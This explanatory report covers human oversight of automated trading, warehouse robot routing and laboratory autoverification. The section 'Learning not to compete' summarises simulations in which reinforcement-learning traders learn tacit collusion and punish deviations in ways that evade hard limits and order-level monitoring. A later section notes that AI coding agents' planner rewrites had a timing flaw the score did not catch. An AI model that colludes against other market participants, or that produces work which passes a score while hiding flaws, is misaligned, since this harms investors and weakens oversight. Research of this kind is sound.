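# Human monitoring of automated trading, warehouses and medical laboratories

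## A control loop with a person watching it

In finance, logistics and medicine, software now makes many routine decisions that people used to make one at a time. A person sets the software's goals, watches it run and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The person on duty is the monitor, who might be an analyst on a trading desk, a technician on a warehouse robot floor or a technologist in a hospital laboratory.

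Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a company. Its broker gives the full quantity, the parent order, to a program that splits it into small child orders and sends one of them, for 300 shares, to an exchange. In a warehouse, coordinating software reroutes a robot carrying a shelf of goods just before it joins a queue in a crowded aisle. In a hospital, an analyser measures a normal potassium level of 4.2 millimoles per litre in a blood sample. The laboratory's software compares the result with preset limits and the patient's previous result, finds nothing unusual and releases it to the doctor without a technologist looking at it, a process laboratories call autoverification.

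Each of these moments is part of a control loop. The software measures something, decides what to do, acts, and measures again to see what changed. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The trading program reads the prices on offer, sends an order for 300 shares, checks whether anyone sold to it, and works out its next order. The warehouse software does much the same with the positions of its robots. The laboratory fits the pattern less neatly, because releasing one potassium result doesn't affect the next sample. Its feedback comes from the doctor, who may order another test, and from the control samples that staff run to check the analyser.

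The person watching runs a second, slower loop around the automated one. They look at the screen, judge whether the process is going well, change a setting or stop the process if it isn't, and then look again.

### Where a learned component can sit

Some of this software follows written rules, and some contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. Learned components can do different jobs in the loop, and the most common in trading seems to be forecasting.

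In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, asked several high-speed trading firms what was inside their programs. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* illustrates the answer with a one-rule program that sends a buy order if the price is forecast to be higher a second from now. Experienced traders could write the forecast as another rule, for instance that a price which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising. The firm could instead fit a statistical model to past data, with a thousand inputs describing recent prices and the orders waiting at the exchange, without changing the buying rule.

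*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) trained models on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to predict what the robots on a floor would do 60 seconds ahead. The best model overall estimated the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4%. Its predicted paths were off by almost nine metres on average. That path error probably matters little for predicting a jam but would matter a great deal for steering a robot.

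A learned component can also choose the action. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error against a score such as profit, produces such a component. The programmer lists the possible actions but does not know in advance which one the model will pick. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use at the firms it questioned, though most of them thought it might become promising. Four years later, the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes self-learning models that adjust the pace of a large order as market conditions change, whereas older programs follow a fixed schedule.

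The remaining job is sorting cases for a person. In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) took 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand and trained models to separate those that software could release from those that a technologist should see. They compared the models with the traditional rules. The correct answers came from predefined criteria, so a high score means that a model agrees with those criteria, but doesn't show whether the criteria pick out the right samples.

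### Four positions for the person

A person can take several roles in a control loop, the most hands-on of which is approving each action before it happens. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, gives the example of a trader who must authorise orders, individually or in batches, before they go to a trading venue. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading because a computer has already set the price, the timing or the size, though some firms might argue otherwise. The classification also seems to fit the trader's work, since approving or rejecting a finished order is a narrower choice than composing one.

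A monitor may instead watch the system run, with the power to stop it. A technician with a live map of the robot floor, for example, lets the robots work without waiting for her and halts them if something goes wrong. This power is useful only if she can stop the system without anyone else's cooperation. Similarly, ESMA holds that a firm that rents its trading software should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

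Handling exceptions only is a different job, though from across the room it may look similar. An exception is a case that the software does not settle itself and passes to a person. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* gives a clear example from a laboratory that tests thyroid hormones. After some tuning, the thyroid system released 77.8% of results automatically. The rest were held results, meaning results that failed a check and waited for a technologist. The technician at the map decides where to look, whereas the thyroid laboratory's software decides what the technologist looks at. If the software wrongly passes a result, nothing in the technologist's queue shows it. (How well people notice failures in either job is a large subject of its own.)

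Finally, a person may audit the system afterwards. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to assess their systems once a year, and the AFM announced that it would ask some firms and banks for the resulting validation reports in the third quarter of 2026. An auditor can find a bad pattern and have it fixed, but only long after the trades have finished.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. A trader can approve a parent order and then only watch the child orders, and a technologist can work on held results in the morning and check a sample of released ones in the afternoon.

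### Levels of automation

The standard way to describe such arrangements comes from underwater machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and especially of their mechanical arms. An operator on the surface could move such an arm joint by joint, or could tell a computer to unscrew a nut and watch while the computer turned, pulled and tested until the nut came free. Between those extremes lay a range of arrangements, which Sheridan and Verplank put on a scale of ten levels. In the shortened form now in common use, the levels run as follows:

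1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects the case for reporting.
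10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

The trading system is at level 5 because the trader authorises each order. The warehouse is at about level 7 because the robots move first and the technician's map shows it a moment later. A single level describes the thyroid laboratory poorly, since it runs at two levels in the same hour. A released result sits in the record for anyone who asks, which is level 8, while a held result waits for a technologist to decide, which is level 4 at most.

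A second difficulty with a single scale is that a system can be highly automatic at one task and barely automatic at the next. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore gave a separate level of automation to each of four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

All three systems gather information almost entirely by machine. The trading program receives a data feed from the exchange. Each robot's record in *DeepFleet* holds its position, heading and goal, and whether it is carrying anything. The laboratory's analyser reads the sample, though a person still has to draw the blood. Analysis is also largely automatic, whether the task is forecasting a price, predicting congestion or comparing a patient's potassium level with last month's.

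The systems differ at the deciding stage. Software at a firm that trades with its own money can decide both what to buy and when. For the pension fund, people decided to buy the 200,000 shares, and the software decides only the timing, price and size of the pieces. *Representing stages and levels of automation on a decision ladder* shows that the degree of automation varies widely within trading. It gives basket trading, where a trader deals in a whole list of securities together, as an example of a low degree and trend following as an example of a high one. In the warehouse, a central coordinator issues the tasks. In the laboratory, the software decides only whether to release or hold a result.

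All three systems act automatically, but the laboratory's actions have less direct effects. A trading system's order can become a binding trade, and a warehouse robot physically moves. When laboratory software releases a potassium result, a number changes on a screen, and a doctor decides what to do about it. The doctor is one more person between the software and the patient, but has little reason to doubt a plausible number.

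### Speed and reversibility

How much a human monitor can do depends on how much time they have and whether errors can be corrected afterwards. The entries below are order-of-magnitude estimates and will vary by site.

| | Trading | Warehouse robots | Medical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the loop runs | Microseconds to minutes, depending on the strategy | About a second for a robot's next move; longer for routes and tasks | Seconds or less to check a result; an hour or two for the whole process |
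| How long an error takes to do harm | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for a collision; minutes for a traffic jam | Minutes to days, depending on when a doctor acts |
| Whether the action can be undone | An unexecuted order, yes; a completed trade, seldom and usually at a cost | A route, yes; an injury or broken goods, no | A report, yes, with a correction; a treatment already given, often not |
| What the monitor sees | Positions, totals and alerts, seldom a single child order | A map of the floor and the robots that have stopped | Held results, but not released ones unless someone looks them up |

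Of the three fields, trading works on the shortest timescales. The AFM found some models with inputs that described the last microsecond of activity, although firms mostly summarised their data over periods ranging from less than a second to minutes. Nobody can approve child orders at the faster end of that range, so a person can approve only the parent order, the strategy or the program's limits.

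A laboratory technologist can read a potassium result before it goes out, and in laboratories without autoverification, technologists do. Other laboratories choose to leave ordinary results to software because it saves labour and waiting time. In the thyroid laboratory, the median time to produce a result fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6. The laboratory could reverse that choice if it accepted slower results and more work, but a high-speed trading firm could not do the same without giving up its business. Warehouses are somewhere in between, because a person could easily direct one robot but not hundreds at once.

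Trading firms, warehouses and laboratories differ in how long they have to undo an action. A trading firm can withdraw an order until someone trades against it, which may happen almost immediately. A laboratory can correct a report until a doctor acts on it, which could take hours, but somebody has to know the report is wrong. Everyone nearby notices a warehouse collision, while a wrong but plausible potassium result can sit in a patient's record indefinitely.

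### Which part is learned

None of this requires machine learning. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation agency, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do, so a list of fixed rules qualifies. ESMA also defines a trading algorithm broadly, as computerised instructions that set at least one feature of an order on their own, and adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Much of the automation in all three sectors still follows fixed rules, so it is worth asking which part of each system, if any, is learned.

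Neither of these two AFM figures measures the share of trading decisions that a learned model makes. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 institutions either used AI or aimed to within a year. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of algorithms at four large firms used machine learning, but it covers only algorithms for standardised, heavily traded products such as shares and futures. At the firms in that 2022 study, the learned part forecast a price, and hard-coded instructions sent, changed or cancelled orders.

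The AFM treats the decision logic of such programs as essentially unchanged, but admits that one could argue the opposite. That argument has some force, because if a program buys whenever the forecast is "up", the forecast in practice determines when it buys. The fixed part guarantees that the program can do only a few kinds of thing, but not that it will do them at sensible moments.

As of 2025, learned models had less direct control in warehouses. Amazon Robotics hoped its forecasting models would later support routing and rescheduling. Until recently, the planning methods with the best record were heuristics, hand-designed search procedures that find good routes without checking every possibility. Some newer research systems use a learned model to guide the search.

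The thyroid system is rule-based, though its designers used more than 1.2 million past results to build it. It consists of twelve error flags from the instruments, a two-step comparison with the patient's earlier results, a set of limits and ten logical rules. A technologist can find the rule that made the software hold a result, which is much harder with a model of a thousand inputs.

Updating the learned parts of a program can also change its behaviour, even though nobody has rewritten an instruction. The firms in the 2022 study regularly updated the weights in their models. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

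Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, because they stay the same when conditions change. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports a case involving electrolytes, blood salts such as potassium. The laboratory had set its release limits a little wider than the normal range to allow for measurement error. When unstable voltage and changes in the water supply shifted some results slightly, the software kept approving them. Staff caught the problem only because the system was still on trial and they were checking its results by hand. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the normal range, though a shifted result that stayed within that range would still pass.

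## How trading software decides and sends orders

The pension fund's 200,000-share trade passes through a chain of programs, each of which decides something the previous one left open. The chain starts with a signal, which is whatever prompts the trade. At a pension fund, the signal may be a manager's decision to own more of a company. At a high-speed firm, it is usually a price forecast. The signal leads to a parent order, which specifies what to buy, how much, and often a deadline and a worst acceptable price.

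An execution algorithm then fills the parent order by splitting it into child orders and choosing when to send each one, how large to make it and what price to offer. A router picks the exchange or other venue for each child order. Some are market orders, which trade immediately at the best prices available. Others are limit orders, which set a price and trade only when someone accepts it. The exchange reports each completed trade to the execution algorithm, which subtracts the amount traded from the quantity remaining and plans the next child order.

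If every child order is for 300 shares, the purchase takes 667 child orders, or one every 35 seconds over a trading day of six and a half hours. A trader could just about approve each one, but she would do nothing else all day, and she probably has other parent orders to look after. It makes more sense for her to approve the parent order and the choice of algorithm.

### Following the market's volume

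If the broker sent the whole order at once, it would use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. One common type of execution algorithm therefore spreads the buying over the day in proportion to how much everyone else is trading. Its target is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the sum of price times volume divided by total volume:

VWAP = Σ (price × volume) ÷ Σ volume

For a smaller order to buy 10,000 shares, the software might split the day into four periods. It forecasts that the market will trade a million shares that day, 30% of them in the first period, so it schedules 3,000 of its own shares for then. It buys those 3,000, but the market trades 450,000 shares in that period instead of the expected 300,000. The software then makes a new forecast for the rest of the day and divides the remaining 7,000 shares accordingly.

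| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market volume, first forecast | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| First schedule | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Market volume, actual then new forecast | 450,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 |
| Revised schedule | 3,000 (already bought) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Average price | €20.00 | €20.10 | €20.20 | €20.40 |

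If the new forecast is right, the market's VWAP for the day is €20.165. The fund pays an average of €20.19 on the revised schedule and would have paid €20.205 on the first one. Revising saves €150 in total but still leaves the fund's average €0.025 above VWAP. With perfect foresight, the software would have bought 3,913 shares in the first period, when they were cheapest. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (2026) points out, nobody can know the rest of the day's market data in advance, so any volume schedule rests on an estimate that may be wrong.

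### Market impact against price risk

A VWAP algorithm follows the crowd whether or not waiting is a good idea. The standard analysis of how long to wait comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. Trading quickly moves the price against the trader, an effect known as market impact. Trading slowly reduces the impact but leaves more shares exposed to whatever the price does in the meantime. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule x that minimises

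E(x) + λV(x)

E(x) is the expected cost of the schedule compared with trading everything at the starting price. V(x) is the variance of that cost, which measures how far it could stray from E(x). λ (lambda) is how much expected cost the trader will accept to remove a unit of variance. The trader can't work out the right λ from market data, because it depends on how much risk she or her client is willing to bear.

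If impact grows in proportion to the speed of trading, the calculation becomes fairly simple. The part of the expected cost that depends on the schedule is proportional to Σnₖ², where nₖ is the number of shares traded in step k. The variance is proportional to Σxₖ², where xₖ is the number still to trade after that step. Equal slices make the first sum as small as possible. Trading everything in the first step makes the second sum zero, though the impact may be enormous. The best schedule for any λ above zero lies between those extremes:

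xⱼ = X · sinh(κ(T − tⱼ)) ÷ sinh(κT), where κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

X is the full quantity, T is the time allowed and tⱼ is the time of step j. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, makes the curve fall steeply at first and then flatten, so the schedule trades more at the beginning. The steepness κ (kappa) increases with the trader's dislike of risk and with the volatility σ, and decreases as the impact coefficient η increases.

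For 10,000 shares in four steps with κT = 2, the formula gives trades of 4,129, 2,631, 1,803 and 1,437 shares. Compared with four trades of 2,500, the schedule-dependent part of the impact cost is about 17% higher and the variance is 46% lower, which would be a good trade-off for many traders.

Almgren and Chriss assume that each price movement is independent of the last, so past movements do not help predict the next one. The best schedule at the start of the day is therefore still the best at noon, unless news changes the volatility or the cost of trading. Almgren and Chriss treated such fixed schedules as a benchmark and acknowledged the model's weaknesses. For instance, with proportional impact, the model gives large and small orders the same time scale, which seems wrong for an order big enough to exhaust the market.

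### Where learning enters

A firm can replace one of the estimates in this chain with a learned model and keep the rest unchanged. Price forecasting is the familiar case, but a firm can also fit a model to produce the new volume forecast in the VWAP example from the morning's trading. If that model is poor, the fund overpays by a few cents a share, but the parent order still caps how much the algorithm should buy.

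In reinforcement learning, the model itself picks the trades. The designer specifies a state, an action and a reward. For executing an order, the state might be the shares left to trade, the time left and recent prices. The action is how much to trade now, and perhaps whether to use a market or limit order. The reward is the money received from a sale or, for a purchase, the negative of the cost.

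Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, trained a reinforcement learning model to divide an order between market and limit orders. It beat traditional benchmark strategies in simulated markets containing traders who acted at random, traders who reacted to imbalances between buyers and sellers, and one trader with a large position to buy or sell. The researchers programmed how these other traders behaved, and real traders may react differently.

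Researchers have a practical reason to stay in simulation, since a model's errors lose real money when it learns by trial and error on a real exchange. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) cites the cost and risk of live experiments, and lets its learned model deviate only somewhat from a VWAP schedule. This seems like a sensible compromise, because the schedule limits how unusual the trading can become.

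Agents built on language models could in principle handle every step from reading the news to placing the parent order. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes such agents finding, negotiating over and paying for purchases with little or no human involvement, but these are purchases of goods and services, not securities. The brokers that have connected agents to trading so far still require a person's approval. According to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, the trading-technology company Your Bourse lets AI agents request hedges and close positions, but a person must confirm. Capital.com, a retail broker, requires two confirmations.

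### What firms run live, and how much of it acts unapproved

ESMA's 2026 briefing gives the clearest regulatory statement on human approval of orders. It reports that some market participants use advanced AI to generate trading signals, which conventional trading software then turns into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". ESMA gives no numbers, so "often" could cover a wide range. It lists reinforcement learning and generative AI among the technologies used. This is a change from 2022, when the Dutch regulator AFM found no reinforcement learning at the firms it questioned, although its sample was small and ESMA looks at the whole EU.

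Other evidence supports this but is not much more precise. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found that firms increasingly use AI to support decisions in areas including algorithmic trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) mention this approval in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* and add that hedge funds often train execution strategies in simulated markets before using them in live trading, but they don't estimate how many funds do so.

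The available surveys are too broad to answer the question. In ESMA's 2026 survey of AI use, 395 of the 728 firms that responded reported a total of 847 uses. Finance Magnates reports that 87% of those uses were internal and only 3% provided investment services. However, ESMA asked each firm for no more than three principal uses, so a firm could use a learned trading model without reporting it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. These figures cover finance as a whole and are now two years old. A new UK survey also covers AI agents. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the law firm Burges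 Salmon expected the results by the end of the year.

None of these surveys counts orders, so the share of trades that a learned model triggers without anyone's approval is unknown. Based on ESMA's description, I think that trading without approval is normal where a learned model's signal feeds fast trading software, and that retail brokers' confirmation steps are a poor guide to professional trading.

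### Approval does not change the category

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. A trader's approval does not take an order out of this definition. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software sets even one parameter, unless it does so only for routing or post-trade processing.

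In a briefing, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) does not count it as algorithmic trading when a program alerts a trader to a cheap share and she chooses the quantity, price and timing herself. If she passes the same order to a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, it becomes algorithmic because the software splits it into smaller orders. A router that only picks the venue falls outside the definition, but a "smart" router that also sets other features of the order falls within it. The briefing is not binding, but the law it explains is, and firms that fall within the definition have to test their algorithms.

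Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA describes as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Retraining fits that description because a retrained model can produce a different forecast, and so a different order, from the same prices. But ESMA says only that it is good practice to consider retesting after retraining, which leaves firms some room to judge whether a particular update matters.

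If firms can choose which updates to retest, small updates can add up to a large untested change. For example, a firm might retest only when an update changes the average order size by more than 5%. If it recalibrates its model every month and the average order grows by 3% each time, no single update triggers a test, but after a year the orders are 43% larger. Comparing each version with the last tested version would trigger a test at the second update.

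EU rules require firms to check that their systems can handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months. A retrained model could easily pass this capacity test and still trade badly. The rules also require scenario analysis, which is more likely to show that retraining has changed the model's decisions, provided the scenarios include the conditions in which they changed.

### Learning not to compete

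Testing one trading program at a time doesn't show how it will behave after other learning programs have adapted to it. Dou and colleagues studied this in a simulated market. In each round, two learning programs know the true value of a short-lived asset. Other participants buy and sell at random, some investors respond to the price without using news about the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total flow of orders. Each learning program earns the asset's value minus its price, multiplied by the quantity it buys.

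Large orders push the price towards the true value, which shrinks the profit margin for both traders. The two would earn more in total if each traded less, but either could gain in the short run by trading more. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, where the traders compete and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, to 1, where they act as a perfect cartel.

Each trader used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. The state consisted of the previous price, the previous asset value and the current value. With 31 price levels, ten asset values and 15 possible order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updated one entry:

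new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α was 0.01, so each round shifted an estimate only slightly. The discount factor ρ, the weight on future profits, was 0.95. The programs first chose actions mostly at random, then gradually switched to those with the highest estimates. They exchanged no messages and could not identify whom they were trading against.

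The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and ended a session only when neither strategy had changed for a million rounds. This took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment. With little random trading and many investors who ignored the news, the traders scored about 0.75 on the scale, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Together, these figures imply that even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above the competitive level.

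To find out what kept the traders from competing, the researchers forced one of them to place a larger order for a single round. That trader made more money in that round. In the next round, both traders placed aggressive orders and did worse, then gradually returned to smaller orders. Economists call such a response punishment, because it makes the original deviation less attractive. When the researchers removed the previous price from the state, the traders could no longer react to each other's past trades, and the score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that reacting to past prices sustained the high profits in this setting.

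When there was a lot of random trading, profits were again above the competitive level, but the programs did not respond to a forced deviation. The high profits came from a learning error. If a large order coincided with random orders in the same direction, it lost a lot of money, and the program lowered its estimate of how profitable such orders were and rarely tried them again. If a large order was lucky, the program's estimate became too high, but it kept placing such orders until the estimate came down. Only the underestimates lasted, so both programs settled on small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Under either mechanism, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price.

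Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves rule out agreement and intent. The objection is fair about the language and probably about the law, since competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, but it does not explain the profits. Dou and colleagues also accept that the learning error might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research.

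Learning time is a more serious problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that where shops change prices about once an hour, the million steps in a well-known pricing simulation would take dozens of years. Trading is faster, but at one round per second, 20 million rounds would still take more than three years of trading days, and 50 billion would take over eight thousand years. Dou and colleagues point out that firms can avoid the wait by training their software in simulated markets, but it is uncertain whether habits learned there would persist against real competitors.

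Real competitors may also run different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learning program with a language-model agent in a product-pricing game. None of the ten runs under each condition produced sustained collusion, although each run stopped after 1,000 rounds. Dou and Goldstein argue in a Wharton interview, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it.

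A similar result has appeared without Q-learning or traders with private information. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of newer reinforcement-learning agents to sell 100 units each over ten steps, in a market based on the Almgren and Chriss model. All ten pairs achieved lower costs than the competitive benchmark. When the researchers forced one agent to make a different first trade, the other sold faster over the next few steps, and the deviating agent lost more than it had gained. However, this market had almost no random price movements, which made it unusually easy for each agent to detect the other's trades.

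Both simulations identify a kind of failure that would be hard to see on a trading desk, although they are far from showing that trading firms' software colludes today. A hard block, a preset limit that a trader cannot override, can stop an order for being too large, but the simulated traders profit by sending orders that are slightly too small. Even the punishment could pass for an ordinary reaction to a price movement. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, recommends that firms focus on monitoring what AI models produce, because explanations of how the models work have practical limits. To detect this failure, a firm would have to compare its model's trading with what a competitive trader would have done, and even then each individual order would look normal.

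## How warehouse software moves robots and picks goods

Warehouse robots can get in each other's way, unlike the thousands of child orders that can pass through an exchange. Each robot takes up space, so its moves limit what its neighbours can do next. The software that directs the robots has to plan for the whole floor at once, and much of the planning aims to keep them from waiting for one another.

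### The storage floor

Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, four-sided fabric bookcases divided into bins. A robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the floor, where a person or a robot arm takes items out or puts new ones in. *DeepFleet* represents the floor as a set of locations joined by permitted moves. At each location a robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Amazon's sorting floors use similar robots, but each carries a single package and uses a small conveyor belt to eject it at a drop-off point.

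Suppose a customer orders a toothbrush. A central coordinator chooses a pod that contains one, a robot to fetch the pod and a station to receive it, then plans a route. The nearest pod isn't always the best choice, because it may be in a busy aisle.

Planning software usually works at several levels of detail. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) explains that uncertainty about the floor grows quickly with time, so detailed plans make sense only for the near future. One program decides which stretches of floor each robot will use and when, and a controller then keeps the robot on its path. The program's map can include one-way roads and a limit on how many robots may use an aisle.

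The robots may have very little information. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a small demonstration fleet in which only the server has the whole plan and the robots don't perceive each other. The server doesn't have their exact positions, because each robot reports only that it has completed an action. If a robot's bumper hits something, the robot pauses for five seconds, and the plan has to allow for the delay.

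### Two robots and one cell

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the usual rules. In each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots may not be in the same cell at once, and two neighbours may not swap places, since they would have to drive through each other.

For example, Robot 1 is just west of a crossing, heading east. Robot 2 is just south of the crossing, heading north, with Robot 3 right behind it. Robots 1 and 2 both need the crossing next, and the software gives Robot 1 priority because its pod is late.

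| Time step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | West of the crossing | South of the crossing | Two cells south |
| 1 | Crossing | South of the crossing (waits) | Two cells south (blocked) |
| 2 | East of the crossing | Crossing | South of the crossing |
| 3 | Continues east | North of the crossing | Crossing |

Robot 3 loses a step even though it had no conflict with Robot 1. The crossing can take one robot per step, so three robots that could have reached it at steps 1, 1 and 2 reach it at steps 1, 2 and 3 at best. The priority rule determines which robots are delayed, but changing it wouldn't reduce the total delay of two steps.

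Software can check every combination of moves for three robots. With 100 robots that can each wait or move in one of four directions, a single step has up to 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Most large fleets therefore need heuristics, some of which plan routes one robot at a time, fitting each new route around the earlier ones.

Another heuristic, PIBT, lets a robot make others move out of its way. If a high-priority robot needs an occupied cell, the robot in that cell temporarily inherits the high priority and has to move, which may force a third robot to move in turn. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the software backtracks and tries a different move.

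### How a floor clogs up

Pushing works badly in an aisle one cell wide. When a robot driving in meets a robot driving out, the rules don't allow them to swap places, so one of them has to reverse. If two more robots have followed the first one in, they must reverse before it can, and if other robots are waiting behind them, none of them can move. This is a deadlock, and software can produce one through a series of moves that were all legal and looked reasonable at the time.

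Ordinary congestion is more common and has a similar cause. Tang and colleagues simulated a floor based on an existing warehouse, with 691 free cells and 100 robots. Of those cells, 470 are in corridors one cell wide, and a single cell connects the two halves of the building. A robot needs four time steps to pick something up, and it blocks any robots behind it while it does so. If three robots are queued behind it, they wait a combined 12 steps.

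The coordinator may detect a jam but not its cause. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026) describes a cluttered aisle where each robot steers around the obstacle, loses some time and carries on. Neither the fleet software nor the operator has information about what is in the aisle, so the software keeps sending robots there. The paper proposes that every robot store short descriptions of what its camera captures, with the time and place, in a shared memory that the operator can search.

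### AI agents that rewrite the planner

An engineer can speed up a particular warehouse floor by adjusting the planner's priorities, but few companies have enough experts to do this at every site. Tang and colleagues tested AI coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on this job, using a simulated floor. In each of six campaigns, an agent had 100 scored attempts to improve a general planner. The original planner completed 1.23 tasks per time step and the best rewritten one completed 1.97, an increase of 60%. The least successful campaigns produced a 22% increase.

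Three of the agents independently found the corridor problem and wrote nearly the same two rules. One gives priority to a robot leaving a corridor, so it pushes incoming robots back instead of being pushed deeper. The other penalizes a pickup that lies behind an occupied cell, so the software tends to send robots elsewhere. The improvements mostly persisted on another layout and with 150 robots. With only 60 robots, which get in each other's way less, 25% to 43% of the extra throughput remained. The gains nearly disappeared when 80% of the tasks were outbound, and two of the rewritten planners then did 6% worse than the original.

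All of this happened in simulation, though Tang and colleagues plan to try reviewed versions on physical robots. The simulator checked every move for collisions, so a bad rewrite could slow the robots down but could not make them collide in an executed plan. Human reviewers still found problems that the score did not reflect. One planner spent up to 880 milliseconds on a preliminary search and then gave the main search a full second, so the code did not guarantee an answer within the one second allowed. The typical improvement changed only 27 lines, which an expert can read. The complete rewrites were 700 to 2,400 lines long, and I doubt that every warehouse operator would read them as carefully as the researchers did.

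### DeepFleet's four models

DeepFleet's models learn from recorded robot movements, without hand-written traffic rules. Amazon Robotics built four designs, which differ mainly in how much of the floor each one takes as input.

The robot-centred model predicts one robot's next action from data on that robot, including its recent history, and on the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects. The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's actions but uses data on the whole floor. The image-floor model represents the floor as a series of pictures, with each location as a pixel, and predicts the next picture. The graph-floor model represents locations as points in a network and passes information between neighbouring points.

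The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement, using its earlier predictions as input for later ones. The path error below is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after the best alignment in time, so a slight delay on the right route adds little error.

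| Model | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Path error | Congestion-delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centred | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

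delay = (actual time − time on an empty floor) ÷ actual time

If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20% of the trip time. An error of 3.4% would put the predicted delay between 19.3% and 20.7%. An error of 187% could put it at about 57%, which is too far off for planning. In the image-floor model, robots sometimes jumped large distances from one second to the next. The researchers suspect that a picture with one pixel per robot represents interactions between robots poorly.

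The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models differed in size and training data as well as design. But size clearly wasn't the main factor, since the smallest model came second on path error with about one-seventieth of the image-floor model's parameters. The robot-floor model was the best at predicting when robots would load and unload.

The robot-centred model also depends on a fixed rule. After the model predicts the robots' actions, a conventional program carries them out one robot at a time, making a robot wait if another has already reserved the cell it needs. The model therefore never has to learn that two robots can't share a cell.

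### From forecasting to faster travel

None of these tests used a model to run a warehouse floor. The robot-centred model learned to reproduce what robots had done under Amazon's existing software, so a perfect version would also reproduce the existing traffic jams. To reduce congestion, Amazon would have to act on the forecasts, for example by predicting the effect of several possible routes and choosing the best.

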